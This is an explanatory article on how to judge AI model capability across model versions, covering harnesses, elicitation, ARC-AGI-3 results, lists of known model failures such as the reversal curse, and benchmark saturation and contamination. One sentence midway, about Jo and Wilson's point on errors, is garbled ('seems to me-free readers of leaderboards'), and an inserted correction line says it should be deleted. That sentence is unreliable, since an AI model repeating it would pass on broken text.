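# Judging AI capability by stable criteria while models keep changing

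## What it means to say that a model can do a task

An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a program, trained on large amounts of data, that writes text and code and, when connected to other software, carries out work on a computer over many steps. Capability evaluation means finding out what such a model can do. Developers evaluate models to track progress, governments to judge risks, and employers to decide which work to give them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks, so test results now also matter in law.

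Models change every few months, so a careful verdict on one model may be wrong about its successor, and an organisation that relied on it has to start again. Some ways of stating and measuring capability remain more useful than others when the model changes, but all of them need a question precise enough to answer.

### Five things to fix

Suppose an insurance company receives several hundred claims a week for water damage in homes, and someone proposes giving them to an AI model. Nobody can say yet whether the model can do the work, because the question leaves too much unspecified.

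"Handling claims" is more than one task. Carro and colleagues describe a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, so the company has to say what goes in (the form, the photographs, the policy wording) and what should come out. If the output is a choice from a fixed list, such as "covered", "not covered" or "refer to a colleague", scoring is easy. If it is a letter to the customer, someone has to judge the letter, and the company needs to decide what makes a letter good (the criterion) before it picks a number to measure that (the metric). Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the two. For example, an insurer that scored letters by how few customers wrote back might end up with letters that discourage replies.

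People always use a model through a *harness*, the software that determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers from one request to the next and how it manages a long history, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. One harness might fetch the customer's whole policy, while another might paste in only the first ten pages, so that the same model misses an exclusion on page fourteen. A claim about capability therefore has to name the model, its version and the harness.

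Whether a model can do a task also depends on effort and budget. A system given five dollars per file, three attempts and a second model to check the result may succeed where a system given ten cents and one attempt fails.

The company must also say how often the system has to succeed. A 70% success rate may save time if a clerk rewrites every draft, but even 99% may be too low if letters go out unread. A later section discusses the problem of measuring success rates that high. The claim also needs a date, because providers replace models and alter settings, and the insurer changes its policy wording.

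With all five in place, the statement might read: *in the first week of December 2026, version 3 of model M in harness H, with one attempt and at most two dollars per file, chose the right policy clause for at least 97% of water-damage claims.* Another person could test this statement, but "AI can handle claims" is too vague to test.

### Capability and performance

*Performance* is what a system did on some occasion, and *capability* is what it can do under stated conditions. Suppose the insurer tries the system on 200 old files and it gets 194 right. The company can measure that performance by counting, but it has to infer that the system is capable of doing about as well on next month's files. The 200 files, together with the answers that experienced clerks agreed on, make up a small *benchmark*, a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the company can use to compare systems.

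A test result can overstate or understate what a model can do. The model may get answers right by luck or by a shortcut that later stops working. Or it may do badly because the testers made little effort to get good work out of it. This effort is called *elicitation*, and it includes giving the model better instructions, better tools, more time, and repeated attempts. If the model scores 60% with the insurer's first prompt and 90% with a second that includes the policy wording, the first score reflected the prompt's limits more than the model's.

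Even when a model's score is well elicited, the test may not measure the ability that people say it measures. The degree to which it does is called *construct validity*. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark meant to test general understanding and reasoning. A single question on it may require remembered facts, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, so when a new model scores higher, it is unclear which of these has improved.

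### Why a score needs a theory behind it

Jo and Wilson argue more broadly that no score measures capability directly. If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, that result applies to those questions, in that wording, under those settings. To conclude that the model reasons well, an evaluator also needs some account of how an ability produces answers, which Jo and Wilson call a theory of capability. Evaluators who simply report the average have adopted such a theory too, without stating it.

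Their theory is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and has no connection with ability, so over enough questions it washes out. Every question counts the same.

A different theory, the cognitive diagnostic model, treats capability as a list of separate skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes both addition and subtraction. In the strict version of the model, a test-taker who has both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks at least one answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut. If ability works this way, a wrong answer does not show which skill is missing, and an average over questions that need different skills is hard to interpret.

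The choice of theory makes a difference in practice. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven openly available language models on eight tasks. One model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm. Item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of the test-taker, gave that model a higher ability on word categories because those questions were harder. The models also did badly at recommending films, and under the cognitive diagnostic model the only available explanation was weak social reasoning. Under a theory that also included world knowledge as a skill, much of the failure counted against world knowledge, and the estimate for social reasoning was markedly higher.

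This is a small demonstration, and the ranking of the models was mostly the same under classical test theory as under item response theory. So an organisation that only wants to know which of two models is better may lose little by using the average score. Item response theory starts to matter when the organisation asks what the better model can do and why it fails.

Jo and Wilson's point about errors seems to me-free readers of leaderboards the more damaging one.

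 *[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is garbled and should be deleted. The text resumes here.]*

Their point about errors is more damaging. People slip more or less at random. Models shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context, so Jo and Wilson write the score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s(xᵢ) is the effect of the phrasing, r(h) the effect of settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, and g(c) the effect of context, such as standing instructions. Asking more questions shrinks the influence of ε. It does nothing about r(h) or g(c) if the settings and context stay the same throughout the run. An evaluator could ask ten thousand questions and report a tiny margin of error around a number that is thirty points off.

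Some engineers reply that a benchmark is only a quick way to compare versions during development. Others care only whether a score predicts results in use, and an employer will sympathise. The insurer doesn't need a theory of reasoning if the score predicts which letters will be wrong, but it does need some reason to think that the test files resemble next month's files in whatever makes them hard. That reason is already a small theory of capability. In practice, Jo and Wilson ask only that the evaluator record on an "Evaluation Card" what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the test holds fixed or averages over, and whether the conclusion still holds under another theory.

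### One test, very different scores

The history of a test called ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how large the context term can get. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, launched it in March 2026. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games. The system receives a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people new to the game, rather than measuring the share of games solved. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The Decoder reported that every frontier model (the most advanced models of the time) scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. By July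 the best verified score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

That puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the records of play showed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI's staff switched on two settings from the company's own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old history instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

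Zeng and colleagues went much further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again at higher reasoning effort and counted the better score, so the budget differed as well as the harness. So the model could learn an unfamiliar game, despite the 13.3% score.

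ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Both sides had a point, and ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. The table takes its scores from two sources. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a model released in September, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports later results, including those of the November model GPT-6.2 Astra.

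| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

Reasoning effort affected GPT-6 Astra's score much more with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings. The maximum-effort run was also the cheapest of the six Standard runs. It cost about $26,000, compared with nearly $50,000 with reasoning turned off.

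GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, scored with a bare interface and its own notes, supports the claim that it learns many unfamiliar games but falls short of the human baseline overall. This is the score to use for comparing providers under equal conditions, and by that comparison Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead. The 100% supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can match the human baseline on every level of the test when it has OpenAI's memory features. That score should matter more to a company that would buy the model with those features, but the company cannot conclude from it that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than Fable, because Fable's 81.2% comes from the Standard harness.

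The same care applies to systems built by third parties. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open model that ran on one graphics card for nine hours, without internet access, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. That is higher than 70.3, but the games were different and the harness let the system write and reuse its own scripts. Frieder also attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices together. The two scores therefore can't be used to rank the underlying models.

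GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores don't show how often the model would repeat them, because ARC Prize publishes a single run rather than an average. They also have little bearing on the insurer's letters. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in his review of the model, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. ARC-AGI-3 could not have revealed that weakness, because its games contain no user and no instructions to misread.

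### A working test for a stable criterion

Suppose a company had written into its rules in March 2026 that it would trust AI with unfamiliar software once a model passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later the rule would have told it very little about which model to trust, or with what. A *stable criterion* is a standard that keeps its meaning when the models change. As a working definition, it has to meet four conditions:

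1. Its definition refers to the task, the people who do it or the decision, and never to current models. "Better than GPT-6.2 Astra" fails, and so does a set of questions chosen because this year's models get them wrong.
2. It has no ceiling that the next models will reach. Once the leading systems all score near the top, the test no longer separates them.
3. Evaluators can measure it again with fresh tasks of the same kind, so that a model gains nothing from having seen the old ones.
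4. It bears on a decision. The organisation can say beforehand what it would do differently at one value than at another.

ARC-AGI-3 meets the first condition well, since human players set its baseline, and the third reasonably well, since ARC Prize keeps some games unpublished. It fails the second because its score has a ceiling. The insurer's measure, the percentage of files with the right clause, also has a ceiling, and a good model may soon get close to it. The company can fix this by grading files by difficulty, for instance by how long an experienced clerk needs for each, and finding the hardest grade at which a system still gets 97% right for two dollars a file. A better model will reach a higher grade, and the company can add harder files when needed. The grade also determines which claims go to the model and which to a clerk.

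## Why lists of known limitations mislead

Many organisations decide what to give an AI model by consulting a list of things that such models get wrong. Suppose someone at the insurance company asked a chatbot last spring to add up the cost of a ruined kitchen, and it got the sum wrong. The company then adopted a two-year policy that bars AI from calculating settlements. The reasoning behind that policy has four steps:

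1. The model failed on this try.
2. So this model cannot do it.
3. So models of this kind cannot do it.
4. So they will not do it while our policy is in force.

Only the first is an observation. Each of the others is a stronger claim than the one before it, and may be false even when that one is true.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote the best-documented lists. In January 2020 he published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, a collection of errors by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. When the text put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When the text said the speaker grew up in Mykonos, GPT-2 wrote that they were fluent in Creole. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. One of their prompts describes a thirsty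 person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They grouped the errors by type, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Others wrote similar lists for later models. Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 problems in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*.

### From one failure to "this model cannot do it"

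Marcus and Davis also got GPT-3 to answer the juice question correctly. When they introduced it as a question about which mixtures are dangerous and offered two answers, GPT-3 chose "safe". They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about drinks, but it is a problem of reliability, which an organisation can address. If the insurer finds a wording that works on its own files, it can build that wording into the harness and test it there.

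Luck also matters, because these models choose their words partly at random. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave an updated GPT-3 the same juice question, and Davis and Marcus did so separately. Their paper, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), reports that Alexander got a clearly correct answer, while they got a flawed one, that the drink was "not going to taste great".

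Sometimes a model's answer is counted as an error because the question was badly posed. GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus counted as an error, and the updated GPT-3 did the same. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander points out that Americans don't normally tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible continuation. When he instead asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

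The tester may also have used an old or free model. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (February 2025), Benjamin Todd complained that Marcus had drawn his latest examples from the free GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's paid model o1 did not make the same errors. Todd attributed the difference to o1 being a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering and can check its own work. The insurer's kitchen sum has the same weakness, because nobody recorded which chatbot was used, whether it had a calculator, or whether a second try would have gone better.

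### From one model to every model of its kind

Marcus concluded from GPT-2's errors that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches", which is a claim about learning from text in general. Alexander objected in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that the evidence did not support so broad a claim. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better, so comparing the two models gave no reason to expect that improvement would stop short of human level. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and she got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is weak evidence, but few people would conclude from her mistakes that she lacks some faculty that adults have. Alexander put the chance that scaling alone would be enough at close to 50-50.

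The same step appears in Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, from 2025. Apple researchers had tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved it with seven discs less than 80% of the time and with eight almost never. Supplying the solution method did not help. Marcus took this as evidence of the limits of LLMs in general. In comments on his post, one reader reported a correct eight-disc solution from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another reported nine discs from a different model. These anecdotes count against a claim that no such model can solve the puzzle at all, but not against Marcus's narrower claim that the models of the time could not solve it *reliably*.

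The *reversal curse* is a harder case for anyone who thinks limitations simply fade. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when asked, in various wordings, who composed the piece, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked about the person. Switching models, changing model size, paraphrasing the facts, and adding training examples that gave other facts in both orders did not help. Real facts showed a similar gap. With ten tries at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

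A failure that survives so many variations looks like a fault of design, and Berglund and colleagues did suspect the prevailing way of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains how that training could produce it. A standard language model learns to predict each word (strictly, each *token*, a word or piece of a word) from the ones to its left, so it assigns a text of L tokens the probability

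p(x) = p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · … · p(xᴸ | x¹, …, xᴸ⁻¹)

Training on "A is B" therefore rewards the model for producing B after A, but not for producing A after B.

If this is right, different training should help, and it does. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model called GLM, trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama scored 0%, and a new method of further training raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also helped. They argued that more data alone would not help, because most facts are rare and appear in too few forms even across the whole internet. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026)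 reports that changing the training data is enough, without changing the ordinary left-to-right design. The claim that "language models cannot reverse a fact" was therefore true of many models in 2023, but it was a mistake to blame their design.

The curse has not gone away, though. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that plain left-to-right training still gives close to 0% on reversed facts. A small Google model trained to restore hidden parts of sentences scored 45% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Both figures fell to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The trained models appeared to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, so the cause that worried Berglund and colleagues may remain even though the behaviour has improved.

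For an employer, the scope of the reversal curse matters more than its cause. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 can reverse a fact when the fact is in the prompt. If the insurer's harness supplies the customer's policy with every claim, the curse doesn't affect the work. If the insurer instead trains a model on its policies and asks it to recall which ones exclude burst pipes, it should test the model with questions in both directions.

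### How long the entries lasted

Several people gave Marcus's examples to later models. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* is a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong.

| Examples | Later model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 failed | Updated GPT-3, June 2022 | 5 to 7 right | *My Bet* |
| 6 that GPT-3 failed | Updated GPT-3, June 2022 | 4.5 right | *My Bet* |
| About 80, passed and failed | Updated GPT-3, June 2022 | 50% right, from 45% in 2020 | Davis and Marcus |
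| The 15 in the first two rows | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 right | *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* |

If someone had written a two-year policy in August 2020 based on those six GPT-3 failures, four of them would clearly have disappeared before the policy expired. All six were gone within 31 months. Limitations can disappear faster than that. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to over 60% between March and September 2026.

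Alexander also made a bet about the fourth step. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when told to put it on the fox. A reader called Vitor thought that getting such relations right would take something close to full human-level AI, while Alexander thought a few months of research would be enough. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best image model available five prompts and have it make ten images for each. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, where a raven holding a key in its beak perches on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

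Three months later Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. Professional image labellers at the company Surge judged that the same pictures satisfied one prompt out of five. Among other faults, the llama had no clear bell on its tail. In January 2024 DALL-E 3 satisfied two prompts. In late 2024 *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four for Imagen 3, while Alexander counted three in the model's pictures from that December. On the agreed day GPT-4o satisfied all five on the first try, and Gwern ruled for Alexander.

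Vitor's prediction failed, and Alexander's timetable was off by more than two years. The written terms and outside judges make both errors visible. An organisation that writes "AI can't do this yet" or "AI will do this by summer" without such terms will find it hard to tell later whether it was right.

### What a repaired example leaves open

The strongest defense of these lists is that fixing an example is weak evidence of fixing the problem it illustrated. In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he and Davis had published their examples, and companies keep their training data secret, so the data might have included the answers. He wrote that what matters is "the replicability of the general phenomena". He offered to bet that, given full access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of new failures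 of the same types within a day. Alexander declined because he expected that too. After GPT-4 came out, Marcus wrote in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* (2023) that it was better in quantity, not in kind. The image bet didn't impress him either, and according to *Open Thread 390* he called Alexander's account of it a "straw man".

Davis and Marcus also objected to how Alexander had tested. He reran only examples that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. This method can make an unchanged model appear to improve. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 prompts right, it will fail about 50 on the first run and get about 25 of those right on a second. GPT-3 did get worse on at least one example. In 2020 it correctly worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 the updated model said five. On the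 whole set the success rate rose by five points, which chance alone could easily produce with 80 examples. Davis and Marcus had also written the examples to be hard, so neither percentage measures how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary requests.

New examples can settle much of this. In one of the GPT-3 prompts, someone who left clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday and has not picked them up asks where they are. GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes." To test the whole class of such questions, an evaluator first writes down what they have in common: an object, a place where someone leaves it, events that may or may not move it, and a question about where it is now. The evaluator then writes a hundred new cases, has several people answer them, and drops any on which they disagree, a step that would have removed the Trenton example. Finally, the evaluator runs both the old and new models several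 times on each published and new example, including those the old model used to pass.

If the new model does much better on the published examples and no better on the fresh ones, Marcus's suspicion is probably right. If it improves on both, this kind of failure has become less common. If it does well until the object has moved four times, the limitation remains, but we know where it begins, which is more useful than knowing whether the model "can track objects".

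Small checks of this sort suggest that the models improved generally, rather than being patched by hand for each published example. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's and saw no sign of hand-made fixes. A commenter on the LessWrong post reworded a couple of the examples for GPT-4, which did just as well. These checks are far too few to give a success rate. Another commenter reasonably argued that if some class of problem will stay hard for these models, sceptics should be able to build a test from it that the models keep failing.

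The bet also ended with a new example of a limitation. GPT-4o had passed all five prompts, but it still had a limit at longer descriptions. Alexander asked it for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. It didn't get the picture quite right.

### Why a model fails, and how long that lasts

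The cause of a failure gives some idea of how long it will last.

| Cause | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | GPT-4 knew little about 2023 when it came out that March | Someone supplies the information |
| Training | The reversal curse | The developer changes the training |
| Architecture (the basic design) | Problems with too many dependent steps | Written-out steps, outside tools or another design |
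| Cost | A free model fails where a slower, paid one succeeds | A bigger budget or a lower price |
| Product rule | Some image models in 2022 refused to draw people | The provider changes the rule, or the user changes provider |

Failures caused by missing information are the easiest to fix and the most certain to recur. No future model will have access to what a customer told a clerk by phone if nobody wrote it down. A rule that sends claims involving such calls to the clerk can stay in place for years, because it depends on the insurer's records and not on the model.

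Architectural limits sound permanent, and some have been proved. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) reports a proof by Binghui Peng and colleagues that transformers, the design behind most language models, cannot solve certain problems that require combining many facts. Peng explained that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that problems can also grow until they are too hard for the larger model. There will always be a limit, but the proof doesn't establish whether the insurer's claims lie beyond it. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve harder problems, though a real model still has to learn to do so.

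Limits on a model's arithmetic are easy to mistake for fixed ones. In early 2023, according to Quanta, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Even after training on 1.8 million examples, GPT-3 failed on combinations of number lengths it had not seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues then gave a model extra information about each digit's position. After training on 20-digit additions, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with 3% for a model without that information. A simpler fix for the insurer's kitchen sum is to include a calculator in the harness.

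Training faults can disappear with the next release, but only if the developer has a reason to fix them. Cost and product rules can change suddenly, in either direction, even when the model's abilities stay the same. Of the five kinds of limitation, missing information and the existence of *some* architectural limit are the safest to plan around, while a particular score, price or refusal is the least safe.

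Finding the cause takes an experiment, usually one that changes a single thing. When GPT-4 miscounted words and letters, Marcus took it as a failure to understand the word "third". Commenters on the LessWrong post replied that GPT-4 could name the third item in a list and the third digit of the third three-digit prime. They blamed the software that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it, which hides the individual letters. The insurer could also change one thing at a time, by putting the missing document in the prompt, adding a calculator or paying for the better model, and note which change makes the failure go away.

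### What an outdated list costs

The more familiar harm is that people keep doing work by hand that a model could do. Under the insurer's policy, clerks may add up kitchen claims for two years when a model with a calculator could have done it from the first week. This is easy to miss because nobody records errors or complaints about work a model was never given.

The opposite error can be worse. Suppose that in 2022 the insurer began to accept photographs as proof of damage if they showed the broken item beside a card with the claim number, because it believed no image generator could follow such exact instructions. That was reasonable when the best model got none of Alexander's five prompts right. By June 2025 a model got all five right at the first attempt, and the check had lost much of its value even though nobody at the company had changed it. A safeguard like this needs a note of the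 AI limitation it relies on, so that someone can check whether the limitation still holds. A later section covers how much a failed test can prove when safety depends on it.

### Failures as tests to rerun

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI at work, suggests a better use for lists of failures. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that July, he advises people and organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of things that their own experiments show AI cannot do today "but which it can almost do", such as writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. They then try those tasks again whenever a model is updated.

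The entries may look much like Marcus's, but they record only the first of the four steps, that a certain model failed on a certain day. Limiting the list to near misses keeps it short and focuses effort on the tasks where the next release is most likely to change a decision. But it leaves out tasks that the model already does well, and the frog example shows that a new version can fail at those. An organisation that relies on a model for such tasks should rerun some of them too.

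A useful entry for the insurer's kitchen sum would give the date, the model and version, the harness, the exact prompt, the number of tries and the suspected cause. It would also name the rule that depends on the failure and keep a few unpublished variants for the next test. It might read: *April 2026, free chatbot, version not recorded, no calculator, one try, wrong total; the ban on calculating settlements depends on this result.* A reader would probably want to rerun the test before renewing the ban.

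## Why fixed tests stop being informative

An organisation that reruns the same test on every new model tends to learn less from it each time. Suppose the insurer does this with its 200 old claim files, and the first three models score 70%, 85% and 93%. After that, the scores barely change, or they change for reasons that have little to do with how well the models handle claims. Five things can go wrong, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

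### Five ways a test fails

Suppose 186 of the 200 files are routine, 10 are hard, and the clerks who wrote the answer key got the other 4 wrong. Models A and B both answer those 4 correctly, so they lose the points.

| | Routine (186) | Hard (10) | Faulty key (4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 186 | 5 | 0 | 95.5% |
| Model B | 186 | 9 | 0 | 97.5% |

Model A fails on hard claims five times as often as model B, but their scores differ by only two points. With 200 files, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.6 points. Comparing the models file by file doesn't help much either. If B wins on four files and A on none, luck would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The test is *saturated*, meaning the leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. With 200 hard files, A would get about 100 right and B about 180, a difference too large to be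 luck.

The faulty files also cap an honest score at 98%. A model that scores 99% must have repeated at least two of the clerks' mistakes, which should make the company suspect that the answer key has leaked. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, had a similar problem. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions (cited in Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026).

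*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples in training, and an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy. Developers can check their own training data for contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes how developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. They looked for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, then for tasks with the same meaning, since a good paraphrase may share no passage with the original. Customers can't run this check on a commercial model, because the training data is secret.

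A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way. The researchers rank a sample of documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples, train a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, and use that classifier to select training text from the whole collection. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes an extreme form called "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritise high scores even while their models lag at the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Training towards a test isn't always a fault, and the insurer would be pleased if a vendor trained a model on thousands of water-damage claims. It becomes a problem when someone treats the resulting score as evidence of how well the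 model handles fire claims, or of its "reasoning".

The last failure is a poor match between the test and the ability it is named after, which can exist from the day the test appears. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares tests of "language understanding" to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the world, but whose last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

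### How many tests have plateaued

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is in 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which appeared in at least five reports by major AI developers. Twenty-three researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and languages, who wrote the questions, and whether the test data was public. The analysis covers 14 properties.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score. They call it *stagnated* if the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the maximum, in which case it may become useful again when better models arrive.

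To compute saturation they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and compare the gap with the noise to be expected in it:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The saturation index S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, which puts R near 0, and S falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives a noise of 3.4 points, an R of 0.30 and an S of 0.92.

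| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached it, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

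The count of 29 benchmarks out of 60, or "nearly half", depends heavily on how the index calculates noise. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, n, but this one divides by the square root of n, which treats the 500 questions of MATH-500 as if there were about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to about 0.14, which counts as low. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, so it is fairly trustworthy, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. Even with the usual formula, the gap between the top models on MATH-500 is too small to rule out chance, so the benchmark is not much use for ranking them.

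The index also leaves out half of the definition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. It therefore can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79%. Scores on LiveBench may spread out again, while the top score on MATH-500 can rise by only one more point.

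Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those older than five years were, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean less noise and therefore a lower index. The 42.9% is probably the more useful number for an employer, because a new test offers little protection if more than four in ten can no longer separate the best models within two years.

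Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age, but the groups differed enough in age that Akhtar and colleagues are cautious about the cause. ARC-AGI was one of the expert-written tests that lasted, though a model has since reached the ceiling of its successor, ARC-AGI-3, in one of the two official harnesses. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Tests in several languages also seemed to hold up better, but they were newer.

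### Why secrecy did not help

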